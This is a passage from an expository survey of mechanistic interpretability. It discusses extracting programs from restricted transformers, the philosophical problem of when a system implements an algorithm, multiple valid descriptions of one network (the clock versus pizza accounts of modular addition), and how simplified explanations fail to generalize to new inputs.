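The first concerns annealing. As the temperature falls, their method gradually replaces the softmax with sparsemax, which can give an option a weight of exactly zero. For the scores 1, 0.6 and 0 at a temperature of 1, sparsemax gives weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, while the softmax still gives the last option 0.18. The second change lets a head blend its strict matching rule with a graded similarity score:

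$$A = g\,A_{\text{rule}} + (1-g)\,A_{\text{score}}.$$

A small network sets $g$ according to how uncertain the rule seems to be. The third change adds position information to the numbers that counting heads sum.

Accuracy on ordering by frequency rose from 76.44 to 80.80 per cent, and the program shrank from 1,334 lines to 894. On a dataset of questions sorted by topic, the program shrank from 5,520 lines to 827 with almost the same accuracy. Lai-Dang and colleagues count only active rules and operations, so these lengths are not comparable with those from 2023. The largest gain in accuracy on the artificial tasks, from 66.78 to 91.81 per cent, was on counting the symbols that occur equally often. But Friedman and colleagues had already reached 98.40 per cent on that task with the original method. Lee and colleagues found that results on it vary enormously with the random starting weights,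 so the improvement may mostly reflect a poor baseline. When they implemented the three changes themselves, mean accuracy on ordering by frequency fell from 81.78 to 64.98 per cent. Their version may differ from the original in important details, but the benefit is clearly not robust.

The blended heads also make it doubtful that the program matches the network exactly. Lai-Dang and colleagues extract the matching rules much as before, and explain that the similarity scores affect the program indirectly, by shaping the rules during training. Their example programs contain neither the scores nor $g$. Unless a head relies entirely on its rule by the end of training, code that contains only the rule will sometimes attend to a different position than the network does. Adding learned positional values to the counts causes a similar problem. Friedman and colleagues had warned that if an MLP takes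 arbitrary numbers as inputs, it may no longer be possible to list all its possible inputs.

### Programs that calculate

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, moved further from lookup tables with the Discrete Transformer, an architecture in which each variable is a single number. Each attention head copies one number from one position, and each small MLP usually combines two numbers into one. Annealing again makes the network settle on which variables each part reads.

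After training, a separate procedure turns the parts into code:

1. Test whether each head follows one of two patterns. It may always look a fixed number of positions back, or it may pick the largest or smallest number in a window of recent positions.
2. Fit a formula to each MLP's inputs and outputs by symbolic regression.
3. Drop variables that have very small weights in the final output, then work backwards from the remaining ones to assemble the program.

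In one task, the network has to output 1 if the current bit $x$ and the previous bit $y$ differ, and 0 otherwise. Two heads both learned to copy the previous bit, and the extracted program computes

$$v = 3.57\,(x - 0.41)(y - 0.41) - 0.61, \qquad \text{output} = -0.56\,v + 0.17\,x + 0.17\,y.$$

Multiplying this out gives about $0.99x + 0.99y - 2.00xy + 0.01$. Apart from rounding, this is $x + y - 2xy$, which equals 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. Few people would see that in the original code, which is accurate but hard to understand without this simple algebra.

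The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, while MIPS had been perfect on 21. Neither method solved the balanced-brackets task, although the Discrete Transformer's program reached 98 per cent. The Discrete Transformer's heads copy one number at a time, and Zhang and colleagues note that combining information from many positions may take more layers as the input gets longer. This may be why counting brackets was difficult. The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS cannot do because it needs discrete states. The comparison covers only part of the MIPS benchmark because Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express.

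These programs are no longer exact by construction. A head passes the first step if it follows a pattern often enough, a fitted formula can be slightly wrong, and even a small discarded weight may matter on some inputs. Zhang and colleagues write that the programs "approximate" the network. Some heads matched neither pattern, though in the cases they traced, the rest of the program did not use the outputs of those heads. The accuracy figures are good evidence that a program matches its network only where the network was almost perfect, as it was on most tasks.

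### A different network from the ones people use

The programs obtained from these restricted transformers do not show how a standard transformer sorts a list or matches brackets. The restrictions also influence which algorithm a network learns. Zhang and colleagues trained one network to output the larger of the last two numbers, and it computed $y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$. When they removed the MLPs, an attention head learned to select the larger number directly.

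Rudin would answer that people should use the readable network instead. If the program that exactly describes this network can do the job, it does not have to describe any other network. The 2023 results support this reply for small classification tasks with limited training data, where the programs did about as well as standard transformers of similar size. But a fair comparison on these tasks would also include pretrained models, because people would otherwise use those.

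The results are strong evidence against using this approach for language models. Lee and colleagues made many changes to the training data and network size, but their best network for adding one- or two-digit numbers got only 76.30 per cent of complete answers right. Adaptive Transformer Programs cannot yet generate text. Longer inputs are also a problem, because many of the rules list positions one by one, and a table for eight positions has no entry for a ninth. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) notes that Transformer Programs are not designed to work independently of input size.

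Better training could close part of the gap, since correct programs often exist that training fails to find. But these programs may be too large to read. Lee and colleagues hand-wrote a correct program for ordering by frequency, and its lookup table grows roughly as $N^V$ for inputs of length $N$ with $V$ different symbols. For inputs of length eight with six symbols, the table has about 262,000 entries. Shorter solutions may exist, but so far these networks have become less accurate and harder to follow as tasks get more difficult.

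Models with looser restrictions may scale better. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, argue that a model can be both interpretable and competitive, though they acknowledge that transparent architectures are often less flexible and less efficient to train. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), however, reports that models designed for interpretability usually do worse than black boxes on large, complex tasks.

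In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while keeping nearly all the weights at zero. In the sparsest models, as few as one in a thousand weights were nonzero. The parts needed for a simple task were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But the researchers expect such models to be "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

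They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, using small networks called bridges to translate between the two models' internal states at every layer. The sparse model is meant to compute the same things in a form that people can read. If this works, it answers the objection about studying a different network, but the results so far are preliminary. The sparse model is also a proxy, so researchers again have to test how faithfully it describes the original.

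## Whether a network has one correct description

Omlin and Giles extracted three different automata from one recurrent network, and all three classified its training strings correctly. Testing them on other strings could have distinguished them. Choosing between descriptions is harder when they always give the same output but reach it by different steps. Interchange interventions are meant to help by comparing internal states as well as outputs. How much they help depends on how freely a researcher may match a description's variables to the network's states. Philosophers were debating how much freedom to allow long before anyone applied the question to trained networks.

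### The rock that runs every program

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that any ordinary physical object, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton. He wanted to show that running the right program cannot give something a mind, since every rock would then have one. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument for automata that take no input. One example uses an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock observed for seven minutes. The rock's surroundings keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice.

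| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| Automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

If A stands for "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B for "s2, s4 or s6", the rock went through the automaton's states in the right order. For any other automaton, a different grouping would give the same result.

Chalmers replies that the mapping must also cover transitions that did not occur. An automaton's table specifies what would happen from every state, including states it never visited during those seven minutes, but Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock did. Had conditions been slightly different, the rock might have gone from s1 to a state the mapping doesn't include. Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects this appeal to what would have happened. But a description meant to predict a network has to cover inputs the network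 hasn't received yet.

Chalmers's reply achieved less than he wanted. Suppose a system gives the right outputs and also keeps a record of every input it has received. Each record determines which state the automaton would be in, so we can group the records by state, and the grouping also holds for inputs the system could have received but didn't. To stand in for states that no input leads to, the system also needs a part that stays in whatever position it is set to. By this standard, a device that always outputs zero and records its inputs implements a program that tests each number for primality and then outputs zero whatever the result.

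Similarly, in the bracket task, a device that stores the whole string and looks up the legal next symbols in a table would count as tracking depth once we label the stored strings `(`, `()(` and `(()(())` all as "depth 1". But the person who wrote the labels would have done the counting, not the device.

Chalmers responded by requiring states made up of separate parts, each with its own place in the system, that can vary independently. A fake implementation could then meet this requirement only if every part recorded the contents of all the others at every step. With three parts, the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times as long as at the start. No real object could store records that long, though Chalmers left open how to exclude such systems in principle.

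### The same trick in a neural network

Similarly, the definition of causal match requires each variable to have its own group of internal values. Trained networks rarely store variables this way, so researchers often use a reversible function, called an alignment map, to re-express the network's state in new coordinates before swapping values.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that this step brings Putnam's problem back. If any reversible map will do, then any algorithm that solves a task passes every interchange test as a description of any network that solves it. The theorem makes five assumptions:

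- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- Every layer's state is different for every input, so the network loses no information about the input along the way.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one state that leads to it.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The map plays roughly the same role as the labels did for the recorded strings. Since every input leaves a different state, a complicated enough map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's variables from it and give each variable its own coordinates. When someone swaps the value of one variable, the map converts the result into a state that leads to the output the algorithm would give. The second assumption gives the network the equivalent of Chalmers's record of inputs. *How Causal Abstraction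 Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the two debates and treats the theorem as an even stronger version of the argument about the rock.

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but the map still has to be found, so the paper also reports training maps on language models from the Pythia family with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm uses a single internal variable to record whether the person acting in the second sentence was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

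With a non-linear map, the algorithm achieved perfect interchange scores on models of every size whose weights were still random. Such models cannot do the task, so the theorem, which assumes that the network succeeds, does not cover these results. I think they are the more damaging finding, because they mean that the map itself can supply an ability that the network lacks.

The maps passed when tested on new sentences with familiar names, but scored low when the sentences used names that were not in the maps' own training data. A test set with only the names from that training data would not have revealed this weakness.

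### What would justify a restriction

Banning all alignment maps would be too strict. In a small network that judged whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, researchers found no groups of units that matched the variables of the obvious algorithm, but a simple rotation of the network's state revealed those variables. Most researchers therefore allow only linear maps, such as rotations.

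This restriction makes a large difference. On the same task, linear maps found the variables in the network's early layers but much less clearly in the third, while non-linear maps found them almost perfectly in all three. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their scores rose roughly as the model learned the task, as they should in a good test. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may add something that isn't in the model.

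One argument for linear maps is that the rest of the network has to be able to use the variable. The next layer begins by multiplying the state by a matrix, which easily extracts a quantity stored along a direction. If decoding a quantity takes a deep network, the original network probably isn't using it in that form. This is a reasonable rule of thumb with some exceptions. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that repeat sequences and store a symbol's position in the size of a vector, and linear maps cannot separate out that position. As of 2025, they knew of no such case in a pretrained language model.

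Their own argument rests on prediction. They accept that every mapping, however contrived, establishes an implementation in a minimal sense, because we can use it to control the network, but they deny that every implementation explains much. In the earlier task with two pairs of objects, one circuit compares each pair and then compares the two results. A second circuit compares the first pair but computes the final answer from all four objects in a single step, so no part of it compares the second pair. Anyone who knows the first result and the final answer can still deduce whether the second pair matched, and under a mapping that includes this deduction, the second circuit implements the first circuit.

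The difference would show when the system meets new kinds of object. If it really has a part that judges sameness, then once it learns to recognise arrows we can expect it to compare them too, but the contrived mapping gives no reason to expect this. On this view, a restriction to linear maps is justified to the extent that descriptions found with them better predict behaviour on new inputs, which researchers can measure. The right restriction may well differ between kinds of network.

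### Counting the descriptions of a tiny network

One network can have a great many descriptions, even without elaborate maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks small enough to check nearly every candidate description. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. They searched in two directions.

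1. Starting from the network, they listed its subnetworks, ran each one with everything else deleted, and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read every remaining unit as a logic gate.
2. Starting from an algorithm, they looked for groups of units that matched its intermediate gates perfectly under interchange interventions.

The first search found 85 perfect subnetworks with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or about 45,500 descriptions in total. The second search tested only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

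It is easy to see how one unit can have several readings. Suppose its value is simply the sum of the two bits.

| Inputs | Unit's value | Cut at 0.5 | Cut at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The unit only adds its inputs, but it looks like an OR gate with the first cut and an AND gate with the second. This is close to Kolen's complaint that how an observer divides up a continuous state determines which machine appears.

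The number of descriptions grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one description in the first search, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match in the second. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 subnetworks that worked.

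These totals exaggerate how many different explanations there are. A subnetwork with one superfluous connection counts as a new explanation, and so does the same algorithm matched to different units. XOR also has only four inputs apart from noise, so the tests can't rule out much. And the first search deletes the rest of the network without testing whether the deleted parts normally contribute. Causal scrubbing, which also tests what a description leaves out, would probably eliminate many candidates, and Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter requirement of this kind. They doubt that choosing the smallest description would solve the problem, since a quite different explanation may need only one more unit. Still, 159 perfect matches for two algorithms is strong evidence against the idea that a perfect interchange score identifies the algorithm.

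### Clocks and pizzas

Those 45,500 descriptions are all of the same network. Two networks trained on the same task may also learn different algorithms, but that is a separate question, because each network could still have a single correct description. Modular addition is the best-studied example.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, some with constant attention, like the networks that Yip and colleagues studied, and others with ordinary attention. They concluded that the transformers with ordinary attention use what they call the clock, the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, and that those with constant attention use another, the pizza. The clock adds the angles of the two numbers on the circle, while the pizza doubles the angle of the point halfway between them.

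On an ordinary clock face, for example, 10 and 3 are at 300° and 90°. Their midpoint lies in the direction 15°, and doubling that angle gives 30°, which is 1 o'clock, the sum of 10 and 3. The midpoints of 0 and 1 and of 11 and 2 also lie in this direction, but at different distances from the centre. For a single circle, the clock algorithm scores each answer with the cosine that Nanda and colleagues found. The pizza algorithm multiplies this cosine by $\left|\cos\big(\tfrac{w}{2}(a-b)\big)\right|$, the midpoint's distance from the centre. The next table gives the score of the correct answer.

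| Numbers | Correct answer | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 11 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 7 and 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The pizza algorithm fails for two numbers directly opposite each other on the circle. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs are close to it. A network handles these pairs by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

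Zhong and colleagues found several differences between the two networks they examined most closely, one with constant attention and one ordinary. If only the midpoint of the vectors for $a$ and $b$ matters, the same small change to either vector should have the same effect on the scores. The similarity between the two effects was 99 per cent in the constant-attention network and 33 per cent in the ordinary one. Zhong and colleagues also removed everything from the number vectors except their three main circles. The ordinary network still answered every question correctly, while the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 91.4 per cent, and to 32.8 per cent with a single circle. With one circle left, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, and the clock formula explained 75 per cent.

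That last comparison seems to conflict with Yip and colleagues, who found that the formula without the extra factor fits an intact network of this type better, because of a second wave in its neurons. Reducing the network to one circle may remove that wave. If so, both results are correct, and the better formula depends on whether the network is intact.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute that there are two algorithms at all. They downloaded both of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released and looked at what enters the MLP's neurons. In each network, a neuron's input is roughly a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$ with the same phase:

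$$\cos(wa + \varphi) + \cos(wb + \varphi) = \cos\varphi\,(\cos wa + \cos wb) - \sin\varphi\,(\sin wa + \sin wb).$$

The two brackets on the right are twice the midpoint's coordinates, so such a neuron depends only on the midpoint, whatever its phase, as in the pizza algorithm. For the group of neurons plotted from each network, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the points filled a disc, whereas the clock algorithm would have put them on the rim. A network that received the two numbers side by side instead of added together produced a torus.

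This is good evidence against the claim that the attention layer of the supposed clock network has already added the angles, but it doesn't explain the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the outputs. Two networks can feed the same midpoint into their MLPs and still differ in how they combine the results, so whether they run "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail the description includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a less detailed account that covers both. Each frequency narrows the answer down to numbers spaced at roughly regular intervals, about every fourth number in one case, and several frequencies together leave only one candidate. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 identify any number below 12. This account is compatible with either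 of the more detailed ones.

A similar debate concerns other groups, which are sets with an operation such as carrying out one rearrangement after another. As Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recount, Chughtai and colleagues claimed in 2023 that the method Nanda and colleagues had found extends to all groups, with matrices taking the place of angles. In 2024, Stander and colleagues described networks that combine rearrangements in terms of cosets, which are sets such as "all rearrangements that move item 2 to place 5". Wu and colleagues later tried to unify the two accounts. The accounts overlap because, if we write a rearrangement as a matrix of 0s and 1s, the entry in row 5 and column 2 is 1 exactly when the rearrangement belongs to the coset just described. Evidence that a network tracks matrix entries can therefore look like evidence that it tracks cosets, or the reverse.

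### Comparing networks without describing them

Sun and Toneva try to establish whether two networks work the same way without first saying how either of them works. Their idea is that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. The test goes like this:

1. Make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect how it does the task.
2. Measure how well a linear function can convert one network's internal states into another's.
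3. Check whether the first network is closer to its own variant than to the second network, then do the same starting from the second.
4. Repeat many times. The score is 1 if each network's own variants are closer only half the time, and 0 if they are always closer.

If the variants are closer 60 per cent of the time, for example, the score is 0.8.

The six hand-coded algorithms mentioned earlier decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list first and two count. Pairs of different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, but pairs of a sorting and a counting algorithm averaged only 0.01, so the score also seems to reflect degrees of similarity. Sun and Toneva then tested the task with the two names, for which earlier studies had found one mechanism in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. The average score was 0.13 between the two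 families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to particular GPT-2 models, and nobody knows why.

If the test is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the results to a large one. But models in the same family share their design and training data, which might make their internal states similar even if they use different algorithms. The test also depends on knowing which parts of a network are irrelevant to the task, and the XOR results suggest that there may be many incompatible ways to identify them. Finally, the test measures similarity with linear functions, so it relies on much the same assumption as linear alignment maps.

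### When two descriptions disagree

Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have long used more than one description of the same system. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics use different terms but predict the same results. If two descriptions of a network agree on every input and every intervention anyone might carry out, people can use whichever they find easier.

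Descriptions that have passed the same tests usually agree only on those tests. A stack and a pair of counters both supply the missing last bracket of a string, as the LSTM in the first section did. But after `([`, the only closing bracket the stack allows is `]`, while the counters allow either `]` or `)`. Running the network on `([` would show which description is wrong, or that both are.

The clock and pizza descriptions give the same answer to every sum that the intact network gets right, so ordinary inputs do little to distinguish them. They predict different results when someone removes all but one circle. This difference matters for pruning, editing or further training the network, but matters little to someone who only wants the answers to sums.

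Disagreements between descriptions are dangerous when nobody has looked for them. If one description of a network includes a rare trigger that changes its behaviour and another leaves it out, the simpler one will look better on any test that misses the trigger. A researcher who has only the simpler description has no indication of which inputs to try, but one who has both can search for inputs on which they differ and try those on the network, much as Weiss and colleagues did with their two automata.

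## Predicting what a network does on new kinds of input

When two descriptions of a network disagree about an input, running the network on that input shows which, if either, is right. But people often want predictions for inputs that nobody has thought of yet, or on which a mistake would have serious consequences. They then have to trust that a description will still match the network on inputs nobody has checked.

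### Two kinds of novelty

An input can differ from the network's training data or from the data used to fit the description. Researchers call both cases "out of distribution", but only inputs unlike the fitting data test how far the description generalizes. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues decompiled transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols and pruned the programs using strings of up to 150. The longer strings were therefore outside the networks' training data but not outside the programs' fitting data. Hayes and colleagues fitted programs for attention heads to simple stories, then tested them on science and common-sense questions. Those questions were unlike the fitting data but probably ordinary for language models trained on large amounts of web text.

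The stable benchmark scores in that test are weak evidence of how widely the programs apply. When Hayes and colleagues deleted the same heads instead, the scores fell about as little until roughly half of the heads were gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama.

A network's outputs are harder to predict when the inputs are also new to the network. A well-trained network is nearly always right on familiar inputs, so any correct program will nearly always agree with it, even if the network computes its answers differently. On unfamiliar inputs the network may be wrong, so knowing the right answer is no longer enough to predict its output.

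*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that a simplified explanation can fit a model well on one distribution and fail after a modest shift. Suppose a description is always wrong about one kind of input, which makes up 0.1 per cent of the original distribution, and right about all others. It matches the network's output on 99.9 per cent of inputs. If that kind of input later makes up 10 per cent of what the network receives, the match falls to 90 per cent. Experiments are needed to determine how often this happens in practice.

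### Simplified attention on nested brackets

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024) reports the most direct experiment. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, on 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They tested whether the networks chose the right closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back. The networks were always right on strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training with other bracket types, and nearly always right on new patterns. On strings nested more than ten deep, they were right about 75 per cent of the time. A stack program would get every bracket right, so it would match the networks on only about 75 per cent of the brackets in those deeper strings.

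The networks resembled Yao and colleagues' hand-designed transformer, in which the second layer's head finds the bracket that needs closing. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues simplified this second head in three ways:

- They recorded its keys and queries on 1,000 training strings, found the few directions in which these vectors varied most, and discarded everything else.
- They sorted the same keys and queries into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster, much as early extraction methods grouped the states of recurrent networks.
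- They gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position. This one-hot attention requires no fitting data.

Simplified networks that kept only four of the 32 dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the originals on familiar patterns. On new patterns, they matched the originals clearly less often, although the originals were still almost always right. Clustering had a similar effect. Anyone who studied the simplified networks would have expected the originals to generalise worse than they did.

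One-hot attention, by contrast, matched the originals on every test set except the deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate. This could happen if, for example, the head gave 40 per cent of its attention to the correct bracket, a `[`, and 30 per cent to each of two `(`. The mixture would favour `)`, but one-hot attention would pick `]`. As with the dark-matter formula, the simpler description was more accurate than its network on unfamiliar inputs and would have been a poor guide to the network's errors.

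Part of the gap on new patterns reflects how easy the strings with familiar patterns were. They had at most 30 symbols, far fewer than the training strings, because long patterns rarely repeat. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues also tested strings drawn from the training distribution, leaving out only exact repeats. Almost all of these had new patterns, and the results were nearly identical to those on the long strings with new patterns, so the proxies already matched the network less well on ordinary fresh strings. Length does not explain the whole gap, because shorter strings with new patterns showed one too. The deeper strings are a clearer case of distribution shift, since neither the training data nor the fitting data contained any.

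### What the proxies lost

The mistakes suggest what the simplification lost. The position just before a closing bracket has the same depth as the matching opening bracket, so both depths are odd or both are even. The networks represent this difference between odd and even depths strongly. The simplified heads kept it but blurred finer distinctions, so they often attended to positions two levels too deep or too shallow. The original networks made the same kind of mistake at shallow depths. Beyond depth ten, the simplified and original networks made different errors, and a simplified version with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

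One proposed cause is that the proxy was fitted only to strings of depth ten or less. A direction that separates depth 12 from depth 14 may hardly vary in those strings, in which case the projection discards it. Fitting the proxy to deeper strings as well should help. It would help less if the network represents a feature only weakly, because projection ranks directions by how much they vary and not by how much the output depends on them. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues point to a similar problem in neuroscience. Some neurons in the retina respond only to an object that moves differently from its background, and experiments with simple bars and grids could not have revealed this.

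Later work supports the explanation from fitting data. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) fitted a sparse autoencoder to the internal states of a small network, then gradually rotated and rescaled the input distribution. The fixed autoencoder became steadily less faithful, while a version that adapted to the shift stayed about as faithful as before. But the method needs some of the new inputs in order to adapt, so it can repair a description after a shift but can't give a forecast beforehand.

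Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues also tried larger transformers, with four layers of four heads, that predicted computer code one character at a time. They trained them on Java functions and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go as well. They simplified one head at a time and measured how often the simplified network agreed with the original on characters the original had predicted correctly, so every disagreement was an error. Agreement was consistently lower on the unfamiliar languages. The worst case was a head that seems to copy names from earlier in the function, like the induction heads of language models. When they reduced its keys and queries to 16 dimensions, agreement on repeated words was 75 per cent for Java and as low as 61 per cent for the other languages.

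The gap was small for spaces and Java keywords, which a network can often guess from nearby characters. Java functions with deeper nesting showed no visible gap, perhaps because the network can infer the next bracket from the surrounding code. When networks translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, longer sequences produced a small gap, and using a familiar verb in new combinations produced none. Gaps therefore seem largest where the answer depends on looking up one precise item.

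All these networks were small, and the researchers simplified one component at a time. Their proxies were also simplified representations, not written programs. A program may extrapolate better, since a rule such as "find the latest open bracket at this depth" applies equally at depths 2 and 12. But one-hot attention, the closest of the three proxies to such a rule, made the networks look more reliable on deep strings than they were.

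Predictions about longer inputs can be better justified for recurrent networks than for transformers. The parity automaton that van Rossem and Saxe extracted using short strings still described its network on strings of 10,000 symbols. A recurrent network's next state depends only on its current state and the next symbol, so once every transition leads back to a state vector that has already occurred, a longer string can only repeat known transitions. No such argument works for transformers, because a longer string can make an attention head compute an average it has never produced before.

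### Circuits on altered prompts

Many explanations of language models describe a circuit, a set of heads and connections that researchers believe carries out a task. The best-known circuit is in GPT-2 small and completes sentences that involve two names. Given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the network has to add "Mary". Researchers described the circuit's algorithm in three steps: find all the names, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that is left.

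*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts that break the algorithm's assumption that only one name is repeated. Adding "Mary was happy" before the part about the drink makes both names occur twice, so the algorithm has no answer. Another sentence about Mary makes hers the most repeated name, so the algorithm should output John. The table gives the logarithm of the odds of Mary over John for the network and the circuit.

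| Prompt | Network | Circuit | Circuit ÷ network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only John repeated | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Both names twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The algorithm failed to predict that the network would still favor Mary. The circuit was also wrong, because it favored Mary far too strongly. On the last kind of prompt, the circuit's odds were about 24 to 1, while the network's were about 3.4 to 1.

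The circuit succeeded because researchers test a circuit by replacing everything outside it with average values. In this circuit, the heads that detect repeated names receive input only from the second "John". That does no harm when John is the only repeated name. When Mary is repeated as well, the full network also responds to her second mention, but the isolated circuit can only suppress John, which happens to give the right answer.

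Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. They found the same 26 components, but with 120 and 130 connections instead of 110. The new circuits reproduced 77 and 78 per cent of the network's preference. So the components carried over well to the new prompts, but the algorithm attributed to them did not. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reports that even changing which name comes first in the original sentence gives a subtly different circuit.

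### Forecasting whether an answer is right

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) argues that researchers should test an interpretation on shifts that preserve the supposed mechanism but break the shortcuts that compete with it. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, ran tests much like this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and their results are the best evidence that knowledge of a mechanism can carry over to new prompts. They tried to predict whether the model's answer would be right:

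1. On familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, use interchange interventions to find where it carries the variables of a known algorithm.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and record its state at that location.
3. Copy this state into runs on several familiar prompts.
4. If the outputs change as the algorithm requires, predict that the model's answer to the new prompt is right.

In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two bounds, and the new prompts used a different currency. In the task with two names, the new prompts were in a different language. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probe predicted correctness from the model's state at the last word of the prompt.

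| Method | Prices, familiar | Prices, new currency | Names, familiar | Names, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Probe | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Copying the variable | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The probe was the best method for familiar prices and almost the worst after the change of currency, so a test on familiar prompts would have favoured the wrong method. Copying the variable gave the best forecasts in eight of ten such shifts. Its advantage was smaller where researchers knew only part of the mechanism. On exam questions with added distractions, copying the variable scored 0.810 and using the model's confidence scored 0.770.

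Some variables in early layers had strong causal effects in interchange tests but were poor predictors, probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

This method has to run the model on each new prompt, so it can flag a likely error but can't forecast one before the model is run. It predicts only whether the answer is right. Huang, Tao and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but in the currency test the model was actually right 91 per cent of the time. With so few errors, false alarms would make up a larger share of the warnings than in the balanced sample.

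### Short programs and longer inputs

The best case for symbolic prediction is based on the task and the training data rather than on any particular network. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* proposes that a transformer trained on short inputs will probably handle longer ones if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to do the task at every length, the task must have a short solution in a programming language called RASP-L, and the training data must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on short inputs.

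RASP-L leaves out the parts of RASP that seem hard to learn. A program may compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but not do arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of a string. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues wrote short programs for counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying strings without repeats, and transformers generalised to longer inputs on all four tasks. The researchers found no simple programs for addition, parity, or copying strings with many repeats. For addition and parity, the networks did no better than chance on inputs only five tokens longer than those in training.

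Stronger evidence came from changing the format of a task to make its program shorter and then checking whether the networks improved. Addition is awkward in its usual format because the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from the last. The researchers reversed the answer and labelled the digits, so that 54 + 37 = 91 became `a5 b4 + a3 b7 > b1 a9`. After training on numbers of more than 40 digits, most networks then added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even with the longest possible carries. Having the network write out the running result helped with parity. Writing out intermediate steps worsened performance on the most-frequent-symbol task, where the steps required a more complicated program than the answer did.

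The idea also led to a correct prediction unrelated to length. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained a transformer to output 1 only if all of 20 bits were 1, but the last five bits were always 1 in the training data, so the network could have learned to ignore them. In RASP-L, however, one line can search the whole string for a 0, and excluding five positions would make the program longer. The trained network answered correctly every time the 0 was among the last five bits.

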